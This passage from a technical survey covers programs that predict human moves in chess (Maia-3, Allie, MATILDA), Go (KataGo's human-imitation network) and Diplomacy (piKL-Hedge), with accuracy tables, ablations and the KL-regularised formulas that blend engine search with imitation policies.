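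Playing strength is a serious confound. The participants' average rating was 1564, so they mostly beat the human and Maia and mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that some may have assumed that strong opponents were machines and weak ones were people. Participants also gave similar reasons for opposite verdicts, citing simple mistakes as evidence of a human in one game and of a weak engine in another. Stronger participants were somewhat more likely to take Maia for a human, but the correlation of 0.38 is not statistically significant in this small group.

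The test used Maia without search, at a rating level where search hardly improves predictions, so it does not show whether search makes an imitator of strong players more convincing or easier to detect. Allie's developers call for a blind test against opponents of similar strength, which would separate style from strength. Maia Chess runs a public game, Bot-or-Not, in which visitors look through a chess game and guess which player was the program, but it does not appear to have published any results.

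## Predicting elite chess players

Search improves predictions most when the players are strong, as the results for Maia and Allie showed. Both programs used value estimates learned from human games. MATILDA, which Carlson published in July 2026, uses Stockfish's evaluations instead and learns how to weight them from human games. Its gains are largest for players rated above 2800, whose moves Maia-3 predicts less accurately than those of players rated 2500.

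### How MATILDA adjusts Maia-3's probabilities

Maia-3 gives every legal move a probability, and MATILDA takes the 16 most probable moves as candidates. Carlson uses the version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, which stays unchanged during training. The candidates include the move the person played in 99.9 per cent of positions from players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7 per cent at 3000 and above.

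Stockfish then searches these 16 moves to a depth of 14 plies, with a limit of ten seconds per position, and scores each one in centipawns. MATILDA also uses these scores to calculate each move's rank and how far its score falls below the best.

A small transformer with 1.7 million parameters combines this evidence with Maia-3's own ranking, a summary of the position taken from inside Maia-3, and the time limit. (It can also use the player lists described earlier.) It looks at all the candidates together and calculates an adjustment δ for each:

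new probability of a = P(a) × e^δ(a) / Σ P(b) × e^δ(b)

P is Maia-3's probability, the sum covers all legal moves, and δ is zero for moves outside the 16. Every δ is zero when training begins, so MATILDA's initial predictions are the same as Maia-3's. Training then changes the δ values to reduce the NLL of human moves.

In the earlier example, the network gives a natural-looking mistake a probability of 0.6, the sound move 0.3 and a third move 0.1. Adjusting the mistake by −1 and the sound move by +1 changes the probabilities to 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09. This lowers NLL by 0.87 nats when the player plays the sound move but raises it by 1.13 nats when the player makes the mistake. If nobody plays the third move, the change improves predictions only when more than about 56 per cent of players play the sound one. MATILDA therefore has to learn both which move the engine prefers and how often players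 at each level find it.

Allie's search has no such step. It keeps λ roughly constant, whereas MATILDA can trust the engine more in one position than in another.

### Gains by rating

The main test uses Lichess blitz and rapid games from June 2025 to May 2026. Carlson trained on the first 85 per cent of each player's decisions and tested on the rest. The table gives the reduction in NLL compared with Maia-3, before adding any information about individual players.

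| Rating | Test decisions | All games | Blitz only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% | – |
| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% | – |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| 3000 and above | 36,650 | 21.9% | 18.5% |

The blitz figures are the fairer comparison because Maia-3 trained only on blitz. The choice matters mainly at ratings of 3000 and above, where 26 per cent of the decisions come from rapid games and the gain on those is 32.3 per cent. In blitz games at that level, top-1 accuracy rises from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Across all games at that level, NLL falls from 1.165 to 0.910 nats, equivalent to a rise in the geometric mean probability of the played move from 31 to 40 per cent.

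The jump at 2800 is partly due to the experiment's design. Stockfish scored all positions from players rated 2800 or higher, but below that level it scored only those from rapid games. MATILDA therefore had no Stockfish scores for the great majority of decisions between 2500 and 2800. Carlson says the gains there were small because Maia-3 already predicted these players well, but the test can't show whether Stockfish's scores would have helped. In rapid games at 2700–2800, where MATILDA did have the scores, the gain was 6.8 per cent, though some of that probably came from learning how people play at the slower speed. The rise from 4.3 to 21.9 per cent above 2800 does not have this problem.

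The top band includes only 105 players, so its gain has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 26 per cent. Predictions improved for 91 per cent of these players, so a few prolific accounts don't explain the result. Memorised openings don't explain it either. In 23 per cent of the top band's test decisions, the player had made the same move in the same position in the training data, but the gain is still 20.9 per cent without these decisions. Carlson trained each model only once, so the confidence interval doesn't account for chance differences between training runs.

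### Isolating the engine's contribution

Unlike Maia-3, MATILDA has access to an engine, receives the time limit, and has a second network. It also trained on many more games by elite players. To isolate the engine's effect, Carlson trained two versions on the same games by players rated 2800 or higher, with the same random seed and schedule, but gave Stockfish's scores to only one. A third version received scores from Leela Chess Zero, which searches differently.

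| Rating | Gain over Maia-3 without an engine | Further gain from Stockfish | Further gain from Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 0.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

Without an engine, the new network and extra games barely improved on Maia-3. With an engine, the gain grew steadily with players' ratings, and the choice of engine hardly mattered below 3000. Carlson attributes Leela's smaller gain above 3000 to its short search of 800 positions per move. Consistent with this explanation, a separate test on an earlier version of MATILDA found that replacing Stockfish's scores with scores from a 21-ply search made no difference between 2800 and 3000 but added 1.9 percentage points to the gain above 3000.

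These versions were smaller experiments, and the one with Stockfish beat Maia-3 by only 10.1 per cent at ratings of 3000 and above, less than half of the final model's 21.9 per cent gain. The ablation shows that engine evidence helps, but not how much of the final model's gain comes from it.

Training on elite games also appears to help, at least in predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves. On 373 decisions from an account attributed to Carlsen, the version without an engine had an NLL 6.2 per cent higher than Maia-3's, and an intermediate version with Stockfish had one 5.4 per cent higher. The final MATILDA, which had trained further on games by players rated above 3000, had an NLL 6.2 per cent lower than Maia-3's. The sample is small, but it suggests that the network must train on games by the very best players to learn how to use the engine's scores to predict their moves.

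### Better on the engine's moves, worse on the others

Carlson also divided the paired test's decisions by whether the player chose Stockfish's top move and whether Maia-3's favourite failed tactically. A favourite fails if Stockfish rates it at least 100 centipawns (one pawn) below the best candidate. The last column gives each group's share of the total reduction in NLL.

| Player's move | Maia-3's favourite | Decisions | Improvement in NLL from Stockfish | Share of total |
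|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's choice | Fails | 886 | 41.3% | 38% |
| Stockfish's choice | Sound | 23,317 | 21.4% | 150% |
| Another move | Fails | 1,673 | −3.8% | −6% |
| Another move | Sound | 23,456 | −4.2% | −82% |

Predictions improve most when Maia-3's top prediction is a mistake and the player finds the engine's move instead. Players rated 2800 and above avoided these mistakes 69 per cent of the time, and those rated 3000 and above did so 83 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 35 per cent. Carlson takes this as the clearest sign that MATILDA captures expert calculation.

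But these 886 decisions are less than 2 per cent of the total. About four fifths of the improvement on Stockfish's moves comes from positions where Maia-3's top move was sound. There, the engine's scores mostly help by shifting probability towards the best of several playable moves, or by raising the probability of Maia-3's top move when it was already the best.

Players departed from Stockfish's choice in about half of the decisions, and in those cases the engine evidence made predictions about 4 per cent worse. These losses cancel nearly half of the improvement on the other moves. The third row covers all of these departures, including both decisions where the player made the same mistake as Maia-3 and decisions where the player picked a move that neither program chose.

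A loss of this kind does not by itself mean that MATILDA gives the engine too much weight. Suppose Maia-3 gives the engine's move a probability of 0.5, players choose it 60 per cent of the time, and a better model raises the probability to 0.6. NLL falls by 0.18 nats when a player chooses the move and rises by 0.22 when a player doesn't. The average still falls by 0.02 nats, because the new probability is correct. Any model that gives good moves higher probabilities will score worse when people play something else.

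The overall fall in NLL shows that MATILDA's probabilities are closer on average to what elite players do, but the improvement is in predicting their good moves. The engine's scores offer little help, and may do some harm, to a program meant to reproduce a grandmaster's inaccuracies or preference for one reasonable move over another. It would be useful to compare the average probability MATILDA gives Stockfish's choice with how often players choose it. If the probability is too high, a program that samples its moves from MATILDA will play more accurately than the people it imitates.

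### Whether the engine's scores stand in for calculation

Some other results fit Carlson's view that Stockfish supplies the calculation Maia-3 lacks. Across all players rated 2500 or higher, MATILDA's gain over Maia-3 is 5.7 per cent when a knight attacks a rook or queen and 4.1 per cent for checks, but only 0.8 per cent for castling. The gain is 0.2 per cent in the first ten plies and 3 to 4 per cent from the middle game onwards. Top players prepare their openings with engines, so if MATILDA were merely predicting memorised engine moves, the gain should be largest early in the game.

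The results for time pressure fit less well. MATILDA's gain is 4.1 per cent when the player has under ten seconds left and 2.6 per cent when the player has more than a minute. If the scores stood in for calculation, the gain should be larger when players have more time, and Jacob and colleagues found that search helped more in slower games. Maia-3 never trained on moves made with under 30 seconds left, so it may have more room for improvement there. Alternatively, strong players may recognise many of these moves at a glance. Stockfish's score measures how good a move is, regardless of how a person found it.

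A larger network can also make up for some of the missing search. On a set of rapid games, the 79-million-parameter version of Maia-3 matched 61.2 per cent of moves by players rated 2500 to 2800, compared with 58.8 per cent for the 23-million version that MATILDA uses. At 2800 and above, the gap was 1.2 points. Carlson chose the smaller version because it is faster and keeps over 99 per cent of the larger one's overall accuracy. But the gap is wider for strong players, so some of MATILDA's advantage would probably disappear in a comparison with the best available Maia-3.

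Engine evidence also helps much more in some positions than in others. Carlson fitted a regression that predicts the benefit of a search from the spread of Maia-3's probabilities, the player's rating, the clock and the stage of the game. Using it to decide where to search produced 82 per cent of the full benefit with half the computation, while choosing positions without it produced 51 per cent. Allie instead divides its search according to predicted human thinking time, and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

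### Few training games above 2600

Maia-3 predicts elite players less well partly because it lacks search and partly because it trained on few of their games. Monroe and colleagues set the same limit on the number of games from each of their 22 rating groups, and all games above 2600 form a single group. Players above 2600, whose ratings span more than 600 points, therefore supplied no more games than players between 1500 and 1600.

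Maia-3 still accepts higher ratings. It represents each rating as a mixture of a weak and a strong endpoint, with the strong endpoint making up 52 per cent of the mixture at 2600 and 64 per cent at 3200. But with so few examples at the highest ratings, little ensures that its predictions change correctly between those two ratings.

Carlson tested this by raising both players' stated ratings from 2400 to 3200 in three fixed positions. In an opening and an endgame position, the predictions at 3200 differed from those at 2600 by a total variation distance of 0.05 to 0.10. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a middle-game position it was 0.39, and the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

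Such a fall could be correct if 3200-rated players preferred other moves in that position, but the training data could hardly have established that they do. Carlson writes that nothing in the top group distinguishes a 2700 player from a 3200 one. This seems slightly too strong, because the groups only control how many games enter training, and the network still receives the players' ratings. Three positions are too few to show how often large swings occur, but they do show that asking Maia-3 to play at 3200 can produce predictions based on little evidence from human games.

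### Engine accounts among the strongest players

The records of elite play also contain many games by machines. Carlson looked up every account in the data and found 1,127 declared engine accounts and 1,777 that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms of service. Together these accounts made 21.5 per cent of the raw decisions, though their share varied greatly with rating.

| Rating | Share of raw data from engine and flagged accounts |
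|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% |
| 3000 and above | 76–98% |

The ranges come from different extractions from the database. The data contained almost no declared engine accounts among players rated 1000 to 2500, so filtering matters little for a model of club players but is essential for a model of elite ones. Filtering also worsens the shortage of data, since only 154 of the 532 accounts rated above 3000 in the raw data remained as verified humans.

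Removing declared engines is easy because Lichess gives them the title "BOT" in the game files. The files don't mark flagged players, so a researcher has to check each account separately. "Verified" here means only that an account was neither declared an engine nor flagged. Any cheat Lichess had not caught would remain in the data, and Stockfish's scores would predict that player's moves unusually well. A few such accounts could inflate MATILDA's gain, but they couldn't produce an improvement for 91 per cent of the top players.

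Monroe and colleagues describe no filter for engine or flagged accounts in Maia-3's training or test data. If there was none, Maia-3 learned partly from engine moves at the highest ratings, and its published accuracy there partly measures how well it predicts engines. Engine games can't fully explain its lower accuracy at those ratings, because its accuracy also falls in Carlson's filtered data, from 62.4 per cent of moves matched at 2500–2600 to 59.8 per cent at 2900–3000.

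### Why Maia-3's largest gains are also at high ratings

Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 improves on earlier models most among very strong players. There is also evidence that it predicts the strongest players poorly. Carlson's comparison of three models on the same rapid games shows how both can be true.

| Rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 23 million | Maia-3, 79 million | Lead of largest Maia-3 over Maia-2 (points) |
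|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 3.4 |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 3.8 |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% | 9.2 |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 9.5 |

Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 is largest for players rated 2800 and above, even though Maia-3 is less accurate there than at 2500–2800. Maia-2 was much worse with these players, partly because it puts everyone rated above 2000 in one band. Monroe and colleagues measured progress over older models, while MATILDA's results show how much a model with an engine can still add.

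Monroe and colleagues also ask whether the highest possible accuracy keeps rising with players' ratings or falls above 2600, as Maia-3's does. Carlson's results suggest that it keeps rising. MATILDA matches 62.8 per cent of moves by players rated 2500 or higher and 68.2 per cent by those rated 3000 or higher, while Maia-3's accuracy falls from 62.0 to 61.1 per cent. Part of MATILDA's rise reflects the larger share of rapid games and repeated openings at the top, but its accuracy for the 3000+ group is still 66.1 per cent in blitz alone. Players above 3000 therefore seem to be more predictable than other strong players, provided the model can identify good moves.

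## Human move prediction in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. There are about 300 legal moves in the middle of a game, so *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the chance of picking a particular one at random at 0.35 per cent. Imitation networks still match more than half of strong players' moves, about the same share as in chess. Most of the free points are plainly irrelevant, and people often play close to their opponent's last stone.

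Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu for near-beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. Professionals have a separate scale.

### Imitation and self-play since AlphaGo

DeepMind began building AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, by training a neural network to imitate human moves. It used about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games on the KGS server. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper, the network predicted 57.0 per cent of the players' moves, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. DeepMind then strengthened the network through self-play and added search.

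AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games. DeepMind compared its network with a similar one trained on the amateur games. The supervised network matched about 54 per cent of professionals' moves, and the self-taught one matched about 49 per cent after three days of training. But the supervised program was a much weaker player, and the self-taught program was beating it within the first day.

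Strong amateurs also choose a different move more often than not from KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play. In the undecided middle-game positions in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, their moves matched the top move from KataGo's search 39.5 per cent of the time.

Networks trained on professional games have improved slowly at predicting moves. Jacob and colleagues list three earlier networks with accuracies of 54.7, 55.3 and 57.7 per cent. Their own reached 57.8 per cent, or 58.5 per cent with search. They note that programs relying on imitation alone had not risen above mid-expert level on Go servers, even when trained on games by masters.

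### One network for every rank and for two centuries

In July 2024 KataGo's developer, David Wu, who was also on Jacob's team, released a second network that imitates people. The release announcement, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, describes the training data only as a large number of games by human players of different ranks and periods. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) lists the network's inputs as the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game.

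Users choose a profile for the network to imitate. The amateur profiles run from 20 kyu to 9 dan, each in two versions, one for the opening style of 2016 and one for modern play. The professional profiles cover the years from 1800 to 2023. Users can also give the two players different ranks, but according to KataGo's guide, the network may behave badly when the gap exceeds nine ranks, because few training games were so uneven.

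The announcement shows how rank changes the predictions of an early version of the network in one position. With the 20-kyu profile, the most likely move follows White's last stone. At 1 dan the network favours moves that make good local shape, and at 9 dan it favours a move at a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best.

Kuboki and colleagues showed that such differences help identify a player's rank. For each of ten profiles, from 10 kyu to 9 dan, they calculated the probability it assigned to the moves in a game. Using these probabilities and two other kinds of evidence, they assigned sets of ten games to the correct one of 11 rank groups 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent without the profiles. The 1-dan profile clearly separated 8-dan from 9-dan players by how low a probability it assigned to their moves, while profiles close to the top rank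 often separated them poorly.

### Accuracy from 16 kyu to 9 dan

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested the network on 1,000 games per rank from the Fox Go server. Most of the games predate the openings that AlphaZero made popular, so they used the 2016-style profiles. They report the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves played. The table shows this mean converted to NLL.

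| Players | Accuracy | NLL (nats) | Accuracy, adjusted for distance | NLL, adjusted for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 40.0% | 2.32 | 46.8% | 2.04 |
| 10 kyu | 44.4% | 2.08 | 50.2% | 1.83 |
| 4 kyu | 47.3% | 1.92 | 52.2% | 1.73 |
| 3 dan | 49.7% | 1.79 | 53.4% | 1.64 |
| 6 dan | 54.0% | 1.54 | 56.5% | 1.45 |
| 9 dan | 56.3% | 1.40 | 57.8% | 1.35 |

As in chess, stronger players are easier to predict. Hsueh and Ikeda found that the network plays too far from the previous stone, and the last two columns show the effect of correcting this fault. On their measure of distance, 16-kyu players moved 6.6 units away on average, while the network moved 11.6. For 9-dan players, the figures were 8.8 and 10.4. Hsueh and Ikeda multiplied each move's probability by a weight that shrinks with distance, which improved accuracy at every rank they tried.

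The fault may come from the settings rather than the network. KataGo's analysis mode ignores earlier moves by default, and the guide recommends turning this history on for human-like play because people respond to recent moves. Hsueh and Ikeda write that the network does not use the preceding positions, so they may have left the setting off. In one of their examples, White answers a stone by playing right next to it. The network gave this reply a probability of 0.077, which is surprisingly low if its input included Black's last move. An older network from the Leela Zero project, which does take earlier positions as input, stayed closer to the previous stone than KataGo's did.

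If the history input was turned off, the unadjusted columns understate the network's accuracy, and the adjustment shows roughly how much knowing the recent moves improves prediction. The gain is 6.8 points at 16 kyu and 1.5 points at 9 dan. In chess, too, earlier positions improved Maia-3's predictions most for weak players.

### Playing strength without search

To imitate a given rank, KataGo's guide recommends evaluating the position once and sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities. The guide says this should match players best up to "mid-high dan level", where the network may begin to fall short. It does not give a measured rating for each profile. In the announcement, Wu compares the predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" means calculating moves ahead. Strong amateurs read accurately, and a network that evaluates only the current position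 cannot check its predictions in the same way.

Programs trained to imitate human players reached this limit long before KataGo's network did. In *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum post about the release, KataGo's developer recalls that programs trained on KGS or professional games had reached 4 or 5 dan without search.

Hsueh and Ikeda measured three of the profiles in matches of 200 games against programs of roughly known rank.

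| Profile | Opponent | Score when always playing the top move | Score when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | Pachi, set to 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | Pachi, set to 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

Always playing the top move makes the network far too strong because, as with Maia, it filters out the mistakes that only a minority of players would make. Sampling from the learned probabilities makes it too weak, even well below the level at which, according to the guide, problems should be expected. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest this is because the probabilities are imperfect and a single terrible move can lose the game. After they also corrected for distance, temperatures between 0.83 and 0.95 produced roughly even matches.

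These results do not settle whether the guide is wrong about kyu and low-dan players. The opponents were programs, and their ranks come from KGS, which may use a different scale from KataGo's training data. Missing move history would also have weakened the network.

### Blending the human policy with KataGo's search

Search adds the reading that the human network lacks, but when that network is KataGo's only one, even a few playouts typically make it stronger than the chosen rank, because it solves tactics that players of that rank would miss. The supplied 5-kyu configuration therefore chooses its moves from the human policy by default.

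For stronger play, KataGo combines two networks. The self-taught network searches the position, and the human policy P then decides among the moves according to

new probability of a ∝ P(a) × e^(u(a) / 0.5)

where u(a) is the move's utility, a mixture of the chance of winning and the expected score. A move that costs 0.5 units of utility, or about 25 percentage points of winning chances, keeps 37 per cent of its weight relative to the best move. In the earlier example of a natural-looking mistake, a sound move worth 0.3 more and a third move, this changes the human probabilities from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 48, 44 and 8 per cent.

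The formula gives the policy that exactly maximises expected utility minus λ KL(new policy || P), with λ = 0.5. KataGo's name for the setting includes "Pikl", after the search method that Jacob and colleagues developed for Diplomacy. Users can adjust strength by changing λ or lowering the temperature.

A later release added a ready-made configuration for 9-dan play with search. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* describes it as very strong, possibly slightly superhuman, with a noticeable human style. This configuration may therefore be too strong to pass for a 9-dan player, while the network alone is probably too weak. A setting in between might fit, but the guide leaves the tuning to users.

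KataGo's value estimates come from self-play, whereas Allie and the programs of Jacob and colleagues learned theirs from human games. A high utility may therefore reflect an advantage that no human player would recognise. The human policy limits the effect on move choice, since a move to which it gives almost no probability stays unlikely unless λ is very small.

### Passing, ladders and distorted records

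A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the human network sometimes passes at the wrong time. Some old game records omit the passes, and with some of the weaker profiles the network may pass while parts of the board are still unfinished. KataGo's guide recommends using the self-taught network to decide when to pass. If its search picks a pass as the best move, the program passes. Otherwise, the program samples a move other than a pass from the human network.

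A ladder is a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board, so a player has to follow it for many moves to see who wins. Hsueh and Ikeda point out that the network receives specialist information about ladders and liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. This information replaces some of the calculation a player would have to do. Most life-and-death problems, in which a group's survival may depend on one exact sequence, have no equally simple input, so the network's first choice of move is probably least reliable there.

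The human network also estimates who will win, and KataGo's guide describes several biases in these estimates. White is usually the stronger player in handicap games, where Black starts with extra stones, so the records can make White's position look better than it is. After a large swing, players may resign or lose their composure. Some records list the wrong rank, some players deliberately keep their rank below their true strength, and some cheat with AI. Cheating also affects the network's move predictions, because cheaters' moves count as human in training, as do those of unflagged engine users in the chess data.

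### Do professionals calculate or remember?

Carlson used the human network to repeat the MATILDA experiment in Go. As in chess, Carlson trained two matched versions, one with scores from a search of the most likely moves and one without, and compared their predictions. The search in Go was run with KataGo.

| Players | Test decisions | Accuracy of the human network | Reduction in NLL from search | 95% interval |
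|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | 19,983 | 52.3% | −0.12% | −0.26 to 0.01 |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 20,130 | 53.5% | 0.04% | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 13,158 | 52.1% | 1.82% | 1.17 to 2.45 |
| Professionals, 2025 | 13,625 | 55.5% | 2.22% | 1.56 to 2.91 |

Search scores helped to predict professionals' moves but not amateurs'. The benefit was almost as large for professionals in 2014 and 2015, who had no superhuman programs to learn from, as for those in 2025. Carlson infers that professionals find moves that score well in a search by calculating, not merely by recalling them from study with engines.

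The similar results for the two periods are good evidence against the simplest version of the recall explanation, but weaker evidence for calculation. KataGo's scores combine look-ahead with the judgement its network learned through self-play, and a professional might recognise a good move that the human network underrates without looking ahead. A version that used KataGo's evaluations without search would help to separate look-ahead from judgement.

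The comparison with amateurs is weaker still, because Carlson scored their moves differently. For professionals, KataGo searched each of 16 candidates separately with 150 playouts. For amateurs, it divided a single search of 100 playouts among 24 candidates, and about 65 per cent of them received no score. Carlson accepts that this could hide a small effect. The professional models were also trained on only about 40,000 decisions, from roughly 120 players per period with three games each, while the amateur models were trained on more than 200,000.

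For 2025, the version with search improved on the original human network by 1.87 per cent and on the version without search by 2.22 per cent. The version without search must therefore have been slightly worse than the network it started from, so part of the 2.22 per cent lead only makes up for that loss.

These percentages are also not comparable with the 21.9 per cent gain for chess players rated 3000 and above, because the Go models trained on far fewer decisions. In addition, KataGo's human network had profiles for professionals of the right period, whereas Maia-3 had trained on few games by players at the top of its scale.

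Hsueh and Ikeda combined the predictions of the network trained on human games with those of KataGo's self-taught network, using 1,000 professional games each from 2012 and 2022. This raised accuracy from 55.5 to 56.8 per cent for 2012 and from 56.6 to 58.6 per cent for 2022. The larger gain in 2022 is what one would expect if professionals had by then learned some of the moves the programs favour, although two years are too few to establish a trend.

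### Human play before and after AlphaGo

Professionals' openings certainly changed. The forum post describes a sharp shift in the human network's predictions between 2017 and 2018 for the 3-3 invasion, a move deep into a corner where the opponent already has a stone. Professionals had long considered the invasion premature in the opening, but people began to copy self-taught programs that played it early and often.

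In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that were new to the recorded games. Because a program judged the moves, a professional who had only memorised the openings it rates highly would also have scored well. The data are clearer evidence of when play changed than of how much professionals' understanding improved.

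Carlson's counts imply that professionals chose the search's top move only slightly more often in 2025 (36 per cent of decisions) than in 2014–15 (33 per cent).

An imitation policy therefore describes how people played at a particular time. The test games for Jacob and colleagues' Go model date from 2015 and 2016, just before the new openings spread. The same model would probably have predicted games from 2018 less accurately, because people were playing differently by then. KataGo's year profiles reduce this problem for older games but end in 2023, so Carlson had to use the 2023 profile for the 2025 games.

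One could also measure the drift by scoring the 2025 games twice, once with the 2014 profile and once with the 2023 profile. If the network imitates both years equally well, the difference in NLL would show how much accuracy a model loses, in nats per move, by being nine years further out of date.

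## Search held close to an imitation policy in Diplomacy

In chess and Go, a short tree search guided by an imitation policy made programs much stronger and slightly better at predicting people. That kind of search does not work in Diplomacy, so Jacob and colleagues designed piKL-Hedge, which looks one turn ahead and penalises every player in its calculations for departing from the imitation policy. With a suitable penalty, the program predicts people as well as the imitation policy does and plays better.

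### The rules of no-press Diplomacy

The standard map divides Europe into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit (an army or a fleet) per centre, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every game year has a spring and an autumn round of movement. At the end of the year, players who have gained centres can build units, and players who have lost centres may have to disband some.

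Each unit receives one order per round. It can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attacker normally needs support to take a defended province. For example, an army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, but the support is wasted if the army in Paris goes elsewhere.

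Players can support each other's units as well as their own, so allies have to guess one another's orders exactly. Without messages, they can only hint at their plans through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) mentions players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland.

About 60 per cent of the games in their archive ended in a draw. The experiments described here divide the points in a draw according to the square of each player's number of centres, C:

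score of player i = Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²

If four survivors hold 16, 9, 6 and 3 centres, they score 67, 21, 9 and 2 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

### Why ordinary tree search fails

A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with three units can combine them in roughly 17,600 ways, and a player with 17 units in about 10²⁴. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a player often has more than 10²⁰ choices per turn. No program can list that many, so an imitation network for Diplomacy chooses a player's orders one unit at a time, with each choice depending partly on the earlier ones.

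Simultaneous orders cause a second problem. Tree search considers one player's move and then the opponent's reply, but Diplomacy players can't reply to each other's orders within a turn. Suppose an attacker can strike either of two equally valuable centres and the defender can guard only one. If the search lets the defender move second, the attack always fails, and if it lets the attacker move second, the attack always succeeds. When both move at once, each should choose a centre at random, and the attack succeeds half the time.

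Search in such games has to look for an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. The policies may need to be random, as in this example.

### One turn of piKL-Hedge

The framework comes from SearchBot, a program that Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. SearchBot keeps the search manageable by considering only actions to which the imitation policy assigns a high probability. An action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. Jacob and colleagues kept this idea but changed how the search chooses among the actions. On each turn, their program works as follows.

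1. The imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players. The limit is lower for players with few units, at about ten actions for three units.
2. The program draws one action for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each player, it works out how every candidate action would have turned out against the six actions it drew for the others. A value network looks at each resulting position and estimates the player's final score. The program keeps a running average of these estimates, Q(a), for every action.
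4. It updates all seven policies, shifting probability towards actions with high averages while penalising departures from the imitation policy.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 512 times. It then averages each player's policies over the repetitions and draws its own action from its average policy. Thirty actions for each of seven players make about 22 billion combinations, but one repetition needs at most 210 estimates. The whole search therefore needs at most about 107,500 estimates.

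The search covers only the current turn, so later turns affect its choice only through the value network. Jacob and colleagues trained that network by taking positions from human games and letting the imitation policy play on for four to eight phases. An older network, trained on human games, then estimated each player's final score, and the new network learned to predict that estimate from the original position. An action's value is therefore roughly the final score the player can expect if everyone plays like the imitation policy afterwards.

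Each player's policy π in the search aims to maximise

u(π, other players' policies) − λ KL(π || τ)

where u is the expected score and τ is the imitation policy, which serves as the anchor policy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), who build on the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write the update in step 4 as

π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]

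The temperature κ shrinks as the search goes on. It prevents the early policies, which rest on only a few samples, from settling on one action too soon. Once κ is close to zero, the formula becomes

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

which is the exact solution for fixed values of Q. KataGo uses the same formula to combine its human policy with the results of its search. In Diplomacy, however, Q depends on what the other six players do, and their policies are changing at the same time.

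If the anchor policy gives every action the same probability, piKL-Hedge leads to a quantal response equilibrium, an older model from economics in which people sometimes choose inferior actions, but exponentially less often the worse those actions are. Using an imitation policy as the anchor also allows for habits unrelated to an action's value.

### How λ changes the choice of action

Suppose the imitation policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search values them at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The most probable action then has the lowest value. The table shows how the solution changes with λ if these values stay fixed.

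| λ | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected score | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.139 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.194 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 2.30 |

At λ = 1, the search has almost no effect. At λ = 0.1, the third action becomes the most probable, so the program would predict a different move. It still plays the other two actions more than half the time combined. At λ = 0.01, it always plays the third action.

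If people play one action r times as often as another, the search plays the rarer action more often when its value is higher by more than λ ln r. With λ at 0.1, an action that people play a third as often has to be worth 11 percentage points more of the final score. With λ at 0.001, about a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the program's average policy can move from the anchor. As the search gets longer, the limit approaches

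KL(π || τ) ≤ D / λ

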